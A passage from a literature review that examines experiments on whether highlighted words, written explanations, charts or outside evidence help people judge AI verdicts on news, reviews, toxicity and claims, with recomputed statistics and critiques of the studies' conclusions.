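The two wrong verdicts labelled a true story as fake and a fake story as true. The researchers chose clear-cut stories for these so that the mistakes would be easier to notice. They then measured how far people moved towards the system's rating:

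AI preference = (final rating − first rating) / (system's rating − first rating)

The score measures how far a reader moves toward the system's rating and is limited to between 0 and 1. For example, a reader who first rates a story 80% true, sees a system rating of 20% and settles on 50% has moved halfway and scores 0.5.

Journalists and crowdworkers both moved significantly less towards the system's wrong ratings than towards its right ones. The difference was 0.92 to 1.26 standard deviations for journalists, depending on the kind of story, and 0.65 to 1.05 for crowdworkers. After seeing the system, both groups still became less accurate on the two stories it had labelled wrongly.

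Schmitt and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers were more prone to "blind trust" than journalists. Crowdworkers probably followed the wrong verdicts more often, but not blindly, and the evidence comes from only two stories. The researchers also say that free text led to overreliance, but their analyses of the wrong verdicts combine all three versions, so they can't show whether free text, highlights or the verdict itself was responsible.

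### Media literacy

Schmitt and colleagues argue that teaching media literacy could give lay readers some of the protection that expertise may offer against a system's mistakes. They say that journalists had significantly higher media literacy than crowdworkers, and that higher literacy can counteract overreliance.

The study's own figures don't support the first claim. Average literacy scores were 5.67 out of 7 for journalists and 5.73 for crowdworkers. The scores came from a questionnaire in which people rated their own skills, with statements such as "I can identify misinformation in news". Other statements were about computer skills and knowledge of plagiarism, which have little to do with judging news. Journalists may also hold themselves to a higher standard than crowdworkers do.

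Without the system's help, crowdworkers were about equally accurate whatever their literacy score, and less accurate than journalists with similar scores. The questionnaire evidently didn't measure whatever made the journalists more accurate. With the system's help, accuracy tended to rise with literacy in both groups, but the researchers don't test whether more literate readers gained more from explanations than from the verdict alone.

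The evidence for protection against wrong verdicts is that journalists with higher literacy scores lost less accuracy on the two wrongly labelled stories. Crowdworkers' accuracy fell sharply across the literacy categories. However, the 27 journalists were split into three categories with very few in each, so the pattern among them could easily be chance.

### Thinking style and knowledge

Need for cognition is the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. People who score highly on it might study an explanation that others would ignore. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, found some support for this in a nutrition experiment. When people saw an explanation but no recommendation, those with a high need for cognition learned more than those with a low need.

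Other results are mixed. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, found no significant difference in accuracy between people with high and low need for cognition. Two earlier studies it reviews may help explain the conflict, because need for cognition mattered when users had to open the explanations themselves but not when the explanations were always visible. The trait may therefore affect who looks at an explanation more than who understands it. This could matter for a news detector like the one in Mohseni and colleagues' experiment, which hid its explanations until readers clicked.

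For news, the most direct test of reader traits comes from Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*. They had 589 people rate 20 headlines before and after seeing a verdict. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early large language model. The researchers then tested whether three traits changed the effect of wrong verdicts, with and without reasons:

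- **Cognitive reflection**, the ability to resist a tempting but wrong first answer, made no significant difference in either group.
- **Trust in AI** made people more likely to accept a wrong verdict without a reason. Adding a reason didn't significantly strengthen this effect.
- **Self-rated knowledge** of the subject gave no significant protection. People who considered themselves knowledgeable were more likely to believe a false headline when a misleading reason accompanied the verdict (p = 0.02).

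Danry and colleagues suggest that the people who called themselves knowledgeable may have been overconfident. But that was the only significant result among six tests of explained verdicts, and six independent tests would produce at least one p value that low by chance about 11% of the time. The result is a reason to doubt that self-rated knowledge protects readers, but only weak evidence that it harms them.

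### Age and general trust

In *Explainable AI for online disinformation detection*, Bezzaoui, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied readers' traits using a display closer to highlights. They showed 344 people an online discussion about vaccines in which a system had flagged two of the six comments as disinformation. One group saw only the flags. The other two groups could also open an explanation that identified the suspicious passages, and for one of them the explanation included the system's confidence score.

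Explanations made people agree with the flags less. Median agreement was 6 out of 7 with the flags alone and 5 in both groups with explanations. Median trust was also lower with explanations, the opposite of what Schmitt and colleagues found. Older people and women agreed less with the system, and generally trusting people agreed more. Being 20 years older corresponded to a drop of 0.36 points in agreement, about the same as adding an explanation without a confidence score. Having a degree or prior experience with AI made no significant difference.

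Bezzaoui and colleagues conclude that designers should adapt explanations to users' age and tendency to trust. Their analysis doesn't show that this would help, because it estimates how each trait relates to agreement across all three groups, not whether explanations affected older or more trusting people differently. They also didn't measure accuracy, so lower agreement could mean healthy scepticism or needless doubt.

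### Political leaning and prior belief

Readers might accept an AI system's advice only when it suits their politics. *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025) found some evidence of this with accuracy labels attributed to ChatGPT. The labels' effect on ratings depended significantly on readers' political leaning and on whether a headline favoured their own side.

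However, these differences were small. Partial eta squared, a standard measure of effect size, compares the variation due to one factor with the variation left unexplained. Based on the published statistics, it was 0.33 for the label itself, but only 0.008 for how the label's effect varied with readers' political leaning and 0.014 for how it varied with whose side the headline favoured. Readers across the political spectrum mostly responded to the labels in the same way. The labels came without explanations, so the results apply only to verdicts.

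*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) examined fact-checks written by a language model. The researchers found minimal evidence that readers' politics or attitudes to AI affected the main results. Among participants who could choose whether to see the fact-checks, those who viewed them and had positive attitudes to AI were more willing to share both true and false headlines. But people who choose to read a fact-check may differ in other ways from those who don't, so attitudes to AI may not be the cause.

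### Explanations tailored to the reader

If readers differ in what they find convincing, an explanation written for a particular kind of reader might work better. In *MisinfoEval*, Gabriel, Lyu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to write explanations for readers of a given age, gender, race, education and political affiliation. They counted an explanation as matched if at least two of these five attributes fitted the person who saw it.

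In a test with 157 people, accuracy was 85.89% with matched explanations and 76.65% in the comparison group (p = 0.008). Gabriel and colleagues describe the comparison group both as "nonpersonalized" and as seeing explanations written for a different kind of reader. If the second description is right, the nine-point difference may show that badly matched explanations lower accuracy, not that well-matched ones are better than generic ones. In an earlier part of the study, people who saw generic GPT-4 explanations were 93.88% accurate, though the two parts involved different participants and procedures. The verdicts were always right, so tailoring might have worked by making readers more willing to accept them.

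## What happens to readers' accuracy when the model is wrong?

In some of the news experiments, every verdict was correct, so persuading readers to accept more verdicts necessarily raised their accuracy. But real classifiers make mistakes, and highlights that make a correct verdict more convincing may also make a wrong one more convincing.

### How following turns into accuracy

Suppose a reader must give each text one of two labels, such as "real" or "fake". Let p be the share of the model's verdicts that are right, f1 the follow rate on right verdicts, and f2 the follow rate on wrong ones, which measures overreliance. When the verdict is right, following it gives the correct answer. When it is wrong, rejecting it does, because only one other label remains. So:

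accuracy = p × f1 + (1 − p) × (1 − f2)

If a reader follows right and wrong verdicts equally often, both rates equal some number f, and the formula becomes:

accuracy = (1 − p) + f × (2p − 1)

The last bracket is positive only if p is above one half. Below that, every extra verdict a reader follows lowers accuracy on average.

In Lai and Tan's hotel review study, readers followed the model's verdict 73.4% of the time with a random heatmap and 78.7% of the time with the real one. The table shows how accurate readers would be at these rates if they followed right and wrong verdicts equally often.

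| Share of verdicts that are right | Accuracy when following 73.4% | Accuracy when following 78.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 87% (the actual model) | 67.3% | 71.2% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 40% | 45.3% | 44.3% |

With the actual model, following its verdicts more often raises these hypothetical readers' accuracy by about four points, even though they cannot tell which verdicts to doubt. Accuracy can therefore rise just because readers are persuaded to follow the model more often.

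Real readers did slightly better than this, with an accuracy of 72.5% using the real heatmap, compared with 71.2%. Solving for the two rates suggests that they accepted about 79% of the model's correct verdicts (f1) and about 74% of its wrong ones (f2). Someone guessing at random would accept half of the wrong verdicts. The five-point gap between the rates added only 1.3 points of accuracy.

Readers who can tell right verdicts from wrong ones follow the right ones more often (f1 > f2), but this gap can arise without help from the highlights. A person who never sees the verdicts and labels 60% of texts correctly will match about 60% of right verdicts and 40% of wrong ones. In Lai and Tan's study, readers followed right verdicts significantly more often than wrong ones with the random heatmap (p = 0.015), which gave them no information about which verdicts to doubt. To show that highlights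 help readers discriminate, researchers have to find a wider gap with highlights than with the verdict alone.

Tafur and Sarkar's news experiment, which had no highlights, shows how verdicts can raise readers' accuracy without widening the gap between the shares of right and wrong verdicts they follow. Their figures imply that readers followed about 79% of right verdicts and 58% of wrong ones, a gap of 21 points. Without verdicts, readers were 60.5% accurate. If they were equally accurate on all the articles, their answers would have matched 60.5% of the right verdicts and 39.5% of the wrong ones, also a gap of 21 points. Seeing the verdicts apparently raised both shares by about 18 points, and accuracy improved only because most verdicts were right.

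How much persuasion pays depends on how much better the model is than its readers. Let h be readers' accuracy without a certain display. Suppose the display wins them over in a random share s of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed with the model. Then:

change in accuracy = s × (p − h)

Lai and Tan's model was 87% accurate, and readers who saw only its verdict were 61.9% accurate. Adding a heatmap raised readers' accuracy by 10.6 points. Persuading readers to accept the model's verdict in 42% of the cases where they would have disagreed with it would account for that entire gain. If the model were only as accurate as its readers, the same persuasion would not improve their accuracy.

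### A model no better than its readers

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*) noticed that in earlier studies of this kind, including Lai and Tan's, the model alone was more accurate than people using it. They designed an experiment in which the model and its users were about equally accurate, so that people could do well only by catching the model's mistakes.

The tasks were to decide whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, and to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. None of these tasks is a judgement of reliability. The researchers recruited 1,626 crowdworkers, and about 100 completed each condition. For the reviews, the AI was RoBERTa, a 2019 neural language model, and the researchers chose 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews on which it was 84% accurate. The comparison group saw the AI's verdict and its confidence.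 Other groups also saw highlights produced with LIME for the reviews, or short written arguments for the logic questions.

On beer reviews and logic questions, the explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone, 89% with the AI's verdict and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights for the predicted label.

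Book reviews were an exception, because when the AI was wrong, people who saw highlights did about 5% better than those who saw only the verdict and confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on book reviews were mostly easy to spot. Unlike most news readers, participants also learned the correct answer after each review, so a few obvious errors could teach them to be wary. One wrote that they stopped taking the AI's advice "after I got 2 incorrect answers".

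The highlights may have had little to add because readers also saw the AI's confidence figure. On both kinds of review, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were in the half of the reviews where it was less confident, so a reader could catch many errors by taking more care when the figure was low. The experiment is therefore a harder test of highlights than a comparison with the AI's verdict alone would be.

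Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting words for both labels, so that readers saw the case against the verdict. In a pilot study with a simpler classifier, this reduced both the harm from wrong verdicts and the benefit from right ones. The main study tested this version and another that showed both sides only when the AI was unsure. With the second version, people tended to agree less with uncertain verdicts than when they saw highlights for the predicted label alone. Neither version made people significantly more accurate overall than seeing only the verdict and confidence.

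### A model that is usually wrong

Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, went further and made the model less accurate than its readers. They showed 480 crowdworkers comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and asked whether a small minority, a minority, a majority or a large majority of other people would call each one toxic. This task also differs from judging reliability, since a toxic comment can be true.

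The model was a recurrent neural network that selected the passages it needed for its prediction. It was 86% accurate on ordinary comments, but the researchers deliberately chose many that it got wrong. Its accuracy on the chosen comments was 37.5%, judged against new ratings from 108 other people. The researchers told participants that the model was "not entirely reliable".

| What people saw with the comment | Accuracy | Agreement with the model | False negatives | False positives | Seconds per comment |
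|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Verdict | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Verdict and highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |

Seeing the model's verdict raised people's agreement with it by about ten points, even though the verdict was usually wrong. People became more accurate on comments the model had rated correctly and less accurate on the rest. Overall accuracy fell slightly, but not significantly. The two-way formula doesn't fit this task exactly, because someone who rejects a wrong verdict still has three answers to choose from.

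Adding highlights to the verdict changed neither accuracy nor agreement. The researchers had designed the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in accuracy, so it could have missed a smaller one. Two other versions, one highlighting a single passage and the other only toxic keywords, did no better. The highlights did make people faster, removing the extra time they otherwise spent weighing the verdict against their own view.

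When people saw highlights without the model's verdict, they missed significantly more toxic comments but wrongly judged significantly fewer harmless ones to be toxic. Carton and colleagues think people concentrated on the highlighted text and neglected the rest. The model highlighted only toxic passages, so comments it classified as harmless usually had no highlights. Among people who also saw the verdict, highlights tended to lower agreement with the model when it classified a comment as toxic and raise agreement when it classified a comment as harmless. People seem to have questioned highlighted evidence more readily than a lack of evidence.

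A similar display for news could cause the same problem. If it marks only suspicious phrases, a false story written in sober language may have no marks, and a reader could take that as a sign that the story is reliable.

### Claims about the world

In *Believe it or not*, Nguyen, Kharosekar and colleagues (2018) asked 113 crowdworkers to judge whether five claims were true, using lists of relevant articles. One group saw only the headlines and their sources. The other also saw the system's estimates of each source's reputation and of whether each headline supported or denied the claim. The display showed the system's intermediate reasoning, including its errors, but did not highlight any words.

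The system misread 80% and 90% of the headlines for two of the claims, 30% for a third, and none for the other two. In a regression on the answers people gave before seeing the system's overall verdict, each wrong reading increased their error by 0.076 on the regression's scale (p = 0.014), while each correct one reduced it by 0.053 (p = 0.064). With only five claims, these estimates are rough, and the difference in size between them could easily be chance. But people evidently tended to adopt the system's mistakes even when they could see the headlines it had misread.

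Highlighting words might have helped readers catch one of the system's mistakes. Many headlines denied a false claim that the golfer Tiger Woods was serving a suspension for failing a drug test, but the system classified them as supporting it. It had learned from articles about a different claim that the words "Tiger Woods" were a sign of support. Readers who saw the name highlighted as the reason for the classification could have realised that it wasn't evidence for the claim.

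In a second experiment, with 109 people, Nguyen and colleagues let one group correct the system's estimates with sliders and watch its verdict change. That group averaged 1.7 more points per claim than the other group, on a task with a maximum of 20, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.17). Their scores tended to be higher on the three claims where the system was less accurate, but some did worse on claims it had already judged correctly. The abstract's claim that people given this option could often improve on wrong predictions is stronger than the statistical test supports.

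### When checking is cheap

The strongest evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance comes from mazes. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people don't accept wrong verdicts simply because explanations dazzle them. They weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. In a simple version of this idea, a reader who would otherwise accept the verdict should check it only if:

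c < q × d × v

Here c is the effort of checking, q is the chance that the verdict is wrong, d is the chance that checking would reveal the mistake, and v is the value of getting the answer right. An explanation can encourage checking by making it easier (lower c) or more likely to succeed (higher d).

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their theory in five studies with 731 people in total. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route passed through a wall.

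On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance. On large mazes, which were hard to solve alone, it significantly reduced overreliance, and an exploratory analysis found that it also raised accuracy. A written version of the same route ("left, up, right…") gave no such benefit, presumably because it was hard to follow on the maze. Raising the payment for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

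In another condition, the route turned blue after it passed through a wall. None of the 15 people in this condition accepted a wrong answer. The sample is small, but the result fits the theory, since the colour change made the mistake almost impossible to miss.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* reports a similar result from a 2025 experiment with text. Explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, both right and wrong. But when an explanation contained inconsistencies, people relied less on wrong answers than when they saw no explanation.

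### Do word highlights make a verdict easier to check?

Anyone can verify an AI's answer to a maze by looking at the highlighted route, because the answer is right if the route reaches the exit without crossing a wall. Highlighted words only show what influenced the classifier, so readers still have to decide whether that influence was reasonable and whether the conclusion follows.

Carton and colleagues found that highlights saved readers time when judging whether comments were toxic, but didn't improve their accuracy. Highlights should work best on tasks like this, where the evidence is in the text itself and a reader can look at the marked phrase and decide whether it is an insult. But many of the comments were borderline, and seeing the offensive phrase doesn't show a reader how many other people would object to it.

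Hotel reviews are harder to check, because a reader can't tell whether "Chicago" is a real clue by looking at the word. For a news story, the facts needed to check it are usually outside the text. A highlight could still save effort by directing the reader to a doubtful statistic in a long article. But feature attribution marks the words that influenced the classifier, which may not be in the claims that most need checking.

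Highlights can also help readers tell correct predictions from wrong ones if they look different when the model is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg, for example, imagine a system that highlights punctuation whenever it makes a mistake. Real highlights often lack such a signal. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined SHAP highlights for a classifier of toxic comments. On comments that the classifier correctly called toxic, the highlights marked insults and emotional words. On some that it wrongly called toxic, they marked single swear words or political terms that were harmless in context. In both cases, readers see a rude or heated word and have to read the surrounding text to tell whether the classifier is right, which is much the same work as judging the comment without highlights.

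People also don't necessarily use highlights to check the AI. Bansal and colleagues asked participants how they had used the AI's help and analysed a sample of the answers. Of the 138 people who mentioned using the explanations, 29 said they used them to read faster, and only 17 to check the AI's reasoning. Someone who skims from one highlight to the next may miss a sentence that contradicts the AI's verdict.

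### Highlights in language models' answers

Since 2025, researchers have also tested highlights in text that a language model writes. In *HoT* (highlighted chain of thought), Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models mark the key facts in a question and then mark where their answers used those facts. Matching colours let a reader trace each step back to the question. The model adds the highlights as it writes, and nothing guarantees that they reflect what influenced its answer, so they aren't token-level rationales.

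The researchers gave each of 63 students ten answers, with up to two minutes per answer to decide whether it was correct. The questions involved arithmetic or reading comprehension, and the answers came from models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. The students were judging reliability, but these answers were unusually easy to check because everything the students needed was on the screen.

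| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that students accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers that students accepted | 27.8% | 45.2% |
| Average time per answer | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |

Students became faster and more trusting, but worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The gap between their acceptance rates for the two shrank from 51 percentage points to 39. Being able to trace facts back to the question evidently didn't lead them to check the reasoning more carefully, which matters because an answer can use the right facts and still make a mistake with them.

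Whether highlights help on average depends on how often the model is right. They raised f1 by 5.7 points and f2 by 17.4 points, so the gain exceeds the loss only if:

p > 17.4 / (5.7 + 17.4) ≈ 0.75

If the model is right 90% of the time, highlights would raise readers' accuracy from about 78% to 82%. If it is right 60% of the time, they would lower it from 76% to 73%. The researchers argue that highlights are still a net benefit in practice because language models are usually right. That holds if accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one. If it is three times as bad, the model must be right about 90% of the time for highlights to break even.

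These thresholds are uncertain. If the published spreads are standard deviations across students and the two groups were about equal in size, the margin of error is about 13 points for the 17-point increase in accepted errors and about 12 points for the 6-point gain on right answers, so the evidence for the harm is stronger than the evidence for the benefit. Students might also follow the model at different rates if they saw errors less often than in this experiment.

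Newer models would answer more of these questions correctly, so highlights would improve students' accuracy on average. But if students behaved the same way, they would still accept about 60% more of the model's remaining errors with highlights than without.

Saving time doesn't always reduce accuracy. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checking AI-generated answers worked faster with retrieved passages than with the full source document, and made judgements of comparable quality. Explanations from a language model also made them faster, but less accurate, because they relied on the explanations too much.

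Another approach is to highlight the parts of an answer that are most likely to be wrong. *SpanUQ* (2026) estimates a language model's uncertainty about each part of its answer, so that a reader can check the doubtful claims instead of the whole text. A reader can look up a doubtful claim, unlike a word that influenced a classifier, so these highlights could considerably reduce the work of checking.

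The paper warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unmarked text. This is a realistic worry, because participants in Carton and colleagues' study became more willing to accept the model's view of comments with little or no highlighting. The danger is greatest when a model is confidently wrong. One common way to estimate uncertainty is to ask a model the same question several times and see whether its answers vary. If it repeats the same false claim every time, the estimated uncertainty will be low and the claim won't be highlighted.

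## Do written explanations or outside evidence help more than highlighted words?

A highlight can only mark words in the text. It doesn't explain why a word matters or supply facts the text leaves out. For example, one claim is that a windmill could spin until it falls apart and never generate the energy that went into building it. Highlighting "never" wouldn't help a reader tell whether the claim is true. In an experiment by Warren and Shklovski, some readers saw a written explanation instead. According to that explanation, the claim distorts a quotation, which said that a badly placed windmill may never repay its energy but one on a good site could do so in three years or less.

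As Guo and colleagues proved, highlights can't raise R, the highest accuracy an ideal reader could reach. Outside evidence can:

R(text, verdict, evidence) ≥ R(text, verdict)

The left side can be larger because no program can work out what the evidence contains from the text and the verdict alone.

This also makes comparisons hard to interpret. If people do better with a sentence about the misquotation than with a highlighted "never", they may find prose easier to understand than coloured words, or they may have learned a new fact. A fair test of format would give both groups the same facts and make the verdict equally clear to both, since anything that reveals or reinforces a correct verdict tends to raise accuracy.

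Neither Lim and Perrault nor Schmitt and colleagues found that written material clearly helped more than highlighted words. Other experiments have compared written explanations with charts, evidence, or no explanation.

### The same facts as text, speech and charts

*Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making* (Robbemond, Inel and Gadiraju, 2022) came closest to keeping the facts constant. The study used 40 claims from Snopes and PolitiFact, ten at each of four levels of credibility. Each of 375 crowdworkers rated four claims, one from each level, on a scale from 1 to 100. A rating was correct if it fell in the quarter of the scale that matched the claim's level, so random ratings would be correct about 25% of the time.

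The written explanation gave the system's label (such as "somewhat credible"), the probability that the claim was true, the number of web articles for and against it, and the average credibility of those sources. Another group heard a synthetic voice read the same words. A third group saw the figures as two bar charts and a pie chart, and two more groups got the charts with either the text or the audio.

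| Format | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No help from the system | 80 | 34.1% |
| Charts | 57 | 38.6% |
| Text | 62 | 47.2% |
| Charts and text | 61 | 49.6% |
| Charts and audio | 57 | 55.3% |
| Audio | 58 | 55.6% |

Every format except charts alone was significantly better than no help. Robbemond and colleagues conclude that text and audio both work better than charts, but the evidence for text is weak. Its advantage over charts was 8.6 points, with a rough 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 17 points. That interval treats all the answers as independent, although each person gave four. Readers also had to work out the label from a percentage in the charts, while the text stated it.

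The comparison between text and audio is cleaner because the words were identical. Audio was 8.4 points ahead of text, nearly the same as the gap between text and charts. The difference might be because people can skim a paragraph more easily than a recording, but it could also be chance.

Readers in this experiment could become more accurate without judging the claims any better. The researchers chose the figures to fit each claim's true rating, so a reader could get every answer right by copying the system's percentage onto the scale. Correct answers rose from 35.5% on the first claim to 63.2% on the fourth. The claims were unrelated, so rating the first three couldn't teach anyone whether the fourth was true, and people had probably become more willing to adopt the system's figure. No group saw the label or the percentage on its own, so the experiment can't show whether the other details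 helped.

### When the colour contradicts the numbers

In Seo and colleagues' second experiment, belief in fake COVID-19 headlines was lower with the red charts, even though their scores partly contradicted the warning. Another group saw the same scores as blue bars measuring credibility instead of falsity, so most of the bars supported the warning. Yet this group's average belief was higher, at 3.22 out of 7 compared with 2.89 for the red charts (p = 0.014).

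The effect didn't recur in a third experiment with 968 people, where the type of chart made no significant overall difference to accuracy ratings. Belief in the fake headlines was already low, averaging 2.15, so the charts had less room to reduce it.

### Explaining how the system works

An explanation can also describe the system in general rather than give reasons for a particular verdict. Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues (2021), in *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?*, tested such explanations with 1,473 Americans, who rated how likely they would be to share 20 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no warnings. Another saw a warning on every false headline, attributed to a system that combined AI with ratings from ordinary people. A third group saw the same warnings, each with an identical description of how the system produced its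 labels.

Without warnings, people were 0.27 points more willing to share true headlines than false ones on a six-point scale. The warning widened this gap by 0.14 points, and the warning with the explanation widened it by 0.22. Both improvements were significant, but the 0.08-point difference between them was not (p = 0.110).

The warnings already marked every false headline and no true ones, so the explanation gave people no further help in telling them apart. Any real gain would have come from making people notice the warning or take it more seriously. People who saw the explanation didn't report more trust in the warnings. Many people also paid little attention to the warnings' content. In the group without explanations, people were more likely to recall seeing a warning with an explanation than one without.

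The explanation seemed to help more for people who were older, more conservative or less educated, or who scored lower on a test of cognitive reflection. These differences are only suggestive, because the study examined six traits and found no significant gain overall.

### Explaining the wording or the speaker

*Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* includes the closest written counterpart to highlights. For this study, researchers used GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, to write two kinds of explanation for claims from PolitiFact. Content explanations discussed a claim's wording, such as emotional or vague language. Like highlights, they drew attention to particular words, but they also explained why those words mattered. Social explanations covered the speaker's job, party and record of accuracy, and the setting in which the claim was made. This information comes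 from outside the text, but it is more about the speaker than about whether the claim is true.

In the first experiment, 213 people judged eight claims about COVID-19. Those who received explanations judged each claim both before and after reading them.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Usefulness rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | not asked |
| Content | 73.1% | 4.39 |
| Social | 70.6% | 4.55 |
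| Both, in agreement | 85.1% | 5.74 |
| Both, in conflict | 60.6% | 4.84 |

Explanations of the wording (content) and of the speaker (social) each helped significantly more than no explanation, and there was no significant difference between them. Showing both helped more than showing either alone when the two agreed. When they conflicted, showing both was not significantly better than showing neither, yet people rated the pair as more useful than a single explanation of either kind.

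The researchers left out the model's verdict to measure the effect of the explanations alone. But each explanation gave reasons why the claim was true or why it was false, and participants had to pass a check on which conclusion it supported, or on whether the two explanations agreed. The explanations therefore still revealed the verdict, as signed highlights did in the hotel review experiments.

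Many people who saw two agreeing explanations seem to have simply followed them. The 41 people in this group had an average accuracy of 85.06%, with a standard deviation of 5.02. With eight claims each, those figures are possible only if 33 people got seven right and the other eight people got six right. Scores usually vary much more when people rely on their own knowledge, as they did in the group without explanations (standard deviation 18.44). One likely reason for the uniform scores is that nearly everyone followed explanations that were right about seven claims and wrong about one.

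### When two explanations conflict

The second experiment used a different crowdsourcing platform. Its 231 participants judged claims about either COVID-19 or politics. Those who received explanations saw two and answered after each. The second explanation sometimes agreed with the first and sometimes conflicted with it. The table shows the accuracy of their final answers.

| Explanations, in order | COVID-19 | Politics |
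|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 56.5% |
| Content, then agreeing social | 73.7% | 70.2% |
| Social, then agreeing content | 68.8% | 77.8% |
| Content, then conflicting social | 31.6% | 29.3% |
| Social, then conflicting content | 35.4% | 22.2% |

The researchers conclude that conflicting explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. But average accuracy was 12 to 34 points lower with conflicting explanations than with none, although the researchers didn't include the group without explanations in their statistical tests.

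When one explanation supports "true" and the other supports "false", one of them must be right. Accuracy of 22% to 35% means that people usually sided with the wrong one. They can't have done so just by trusting whichever explanation came first. Suppose the content explanation is right in a share c of the conflicts. A reader who always trusts the first explanation would have these scores:

content first: c

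social first: 1 − c

The two scores would add up to 100% for a reader who always trusts the first explanation or always trusts the second. The actual scores add up to only 67% for COVID-19 and 51% for politics. If both orders used the same claims, something about the explanations must have misled people. Perhaps the wrong explanations were more convincing, or people preferred a kind of explanation that happened to be wrong more often.

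The order of the explanations had no significant effect on plain accuracy. It mattered only for COVID-19 when the researchers weighted accuracy by people's confidence. With the social explanation first, people scored 69.1 when the second explanation agreed and 17.9 when it conflicted, a gap of 51 points. With the content explanation first, the gap was only 8 points. In plain accuracy, the gap was smaller with the social explanation first (33 points) than with the content explanation first (42 points), so the order seems to have affected people's confidence more than their answers.

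Some participants commented that a conflict had strengthened their original opinion, while others described weighing the two arguments. Several wanted evidence for the claim itself. Neither emotional wording nor a politician's poor record can show that a particular statement is false.

### Evidence one click away

Warren and Shklovski's experiment, which also forms a chapter of Sun's thesis, gave readers that kind of evidence. In it, 208 crowdworkers assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, they saw a verdict from Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized language model, and the model's certainty as a percentage. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants could click to open the two documents the model had used.

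Each of three groups read a different kind of written explanation. The first group read reasons for the verdict. The second read reasons for the model's certainty or uncertainty, which described where the claim and the documents agreed or conflicted. The third, as a control, saw only the verdict and the percentage restated. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Difference |
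|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty restated | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points |

All three groups used right verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones. The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the verdicts, or on how well they told right ones from wrong ones. Small effects are still possible, because the margin of error for a difference between two groups is at least eight points. The rates aren't comparable with follow rates from true-or-false tasks, because readers who were unsure could choose to do more research.

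In the control group, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 57% of those who saw written reasons for the verdict and 55% of those who saw written reasons for the certainty. The written reasons apparently saved people some reading without making them noticeably worse at judging the verdicts.

Every group had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much difference the evidence made. People named it as a basis for 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information, and all but three of the 208 opened at least one document. In earlier studies that Warren and Shklovski cite, where people had to follow links to outside pages, only 10% to 28% did so.

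In the preparatory sessions, the researchers first asked people whether each claim was true and gave them unlimited time. After three sessions, they noticed that people often read the documents and ignored the AI, so they changed the question and added a five-minute limit to get people to pay more attention to the system. Three sessions are very few, but they suggest that people with relevant evidence and enough time may have little use for a model's verdict, however well it is explained.

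Having the evidence on screen also lets a reader catch a bad explanation. For the windmill claim, one headline denied that a professor had ever said this. The explanation of the model's certainty correctly cited the headline as evidence against the claim, but also cited a few of its words, including "never generate", as evidence for the claim. Anyone who reads the whole headline can see the mistake. One participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

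### Convincing explanations that are wrong

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared written explanations with outside evidence more directly. In their experiments, 80 crowdworkers checked claims using either a language model's judgement and explanation or passages from a search engine. People relied too much on the language model when its explanation was wrong. Si and colleagues conclude that such explanations may not be a reliable replacement for reading the passages, especially when mistakes have serious consequences.

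This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format either. The model's explanation stated a conclusion, whereas readers of the passages had to reach their own, and the two contained different information. But the experiments do address a practical question, which is whether a service that checks claims should show users a model's summary, the underlying sources, or both.

Models made more mistakes in 2023 than in 2026, but *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that people can still rely too much on a model's explanations.

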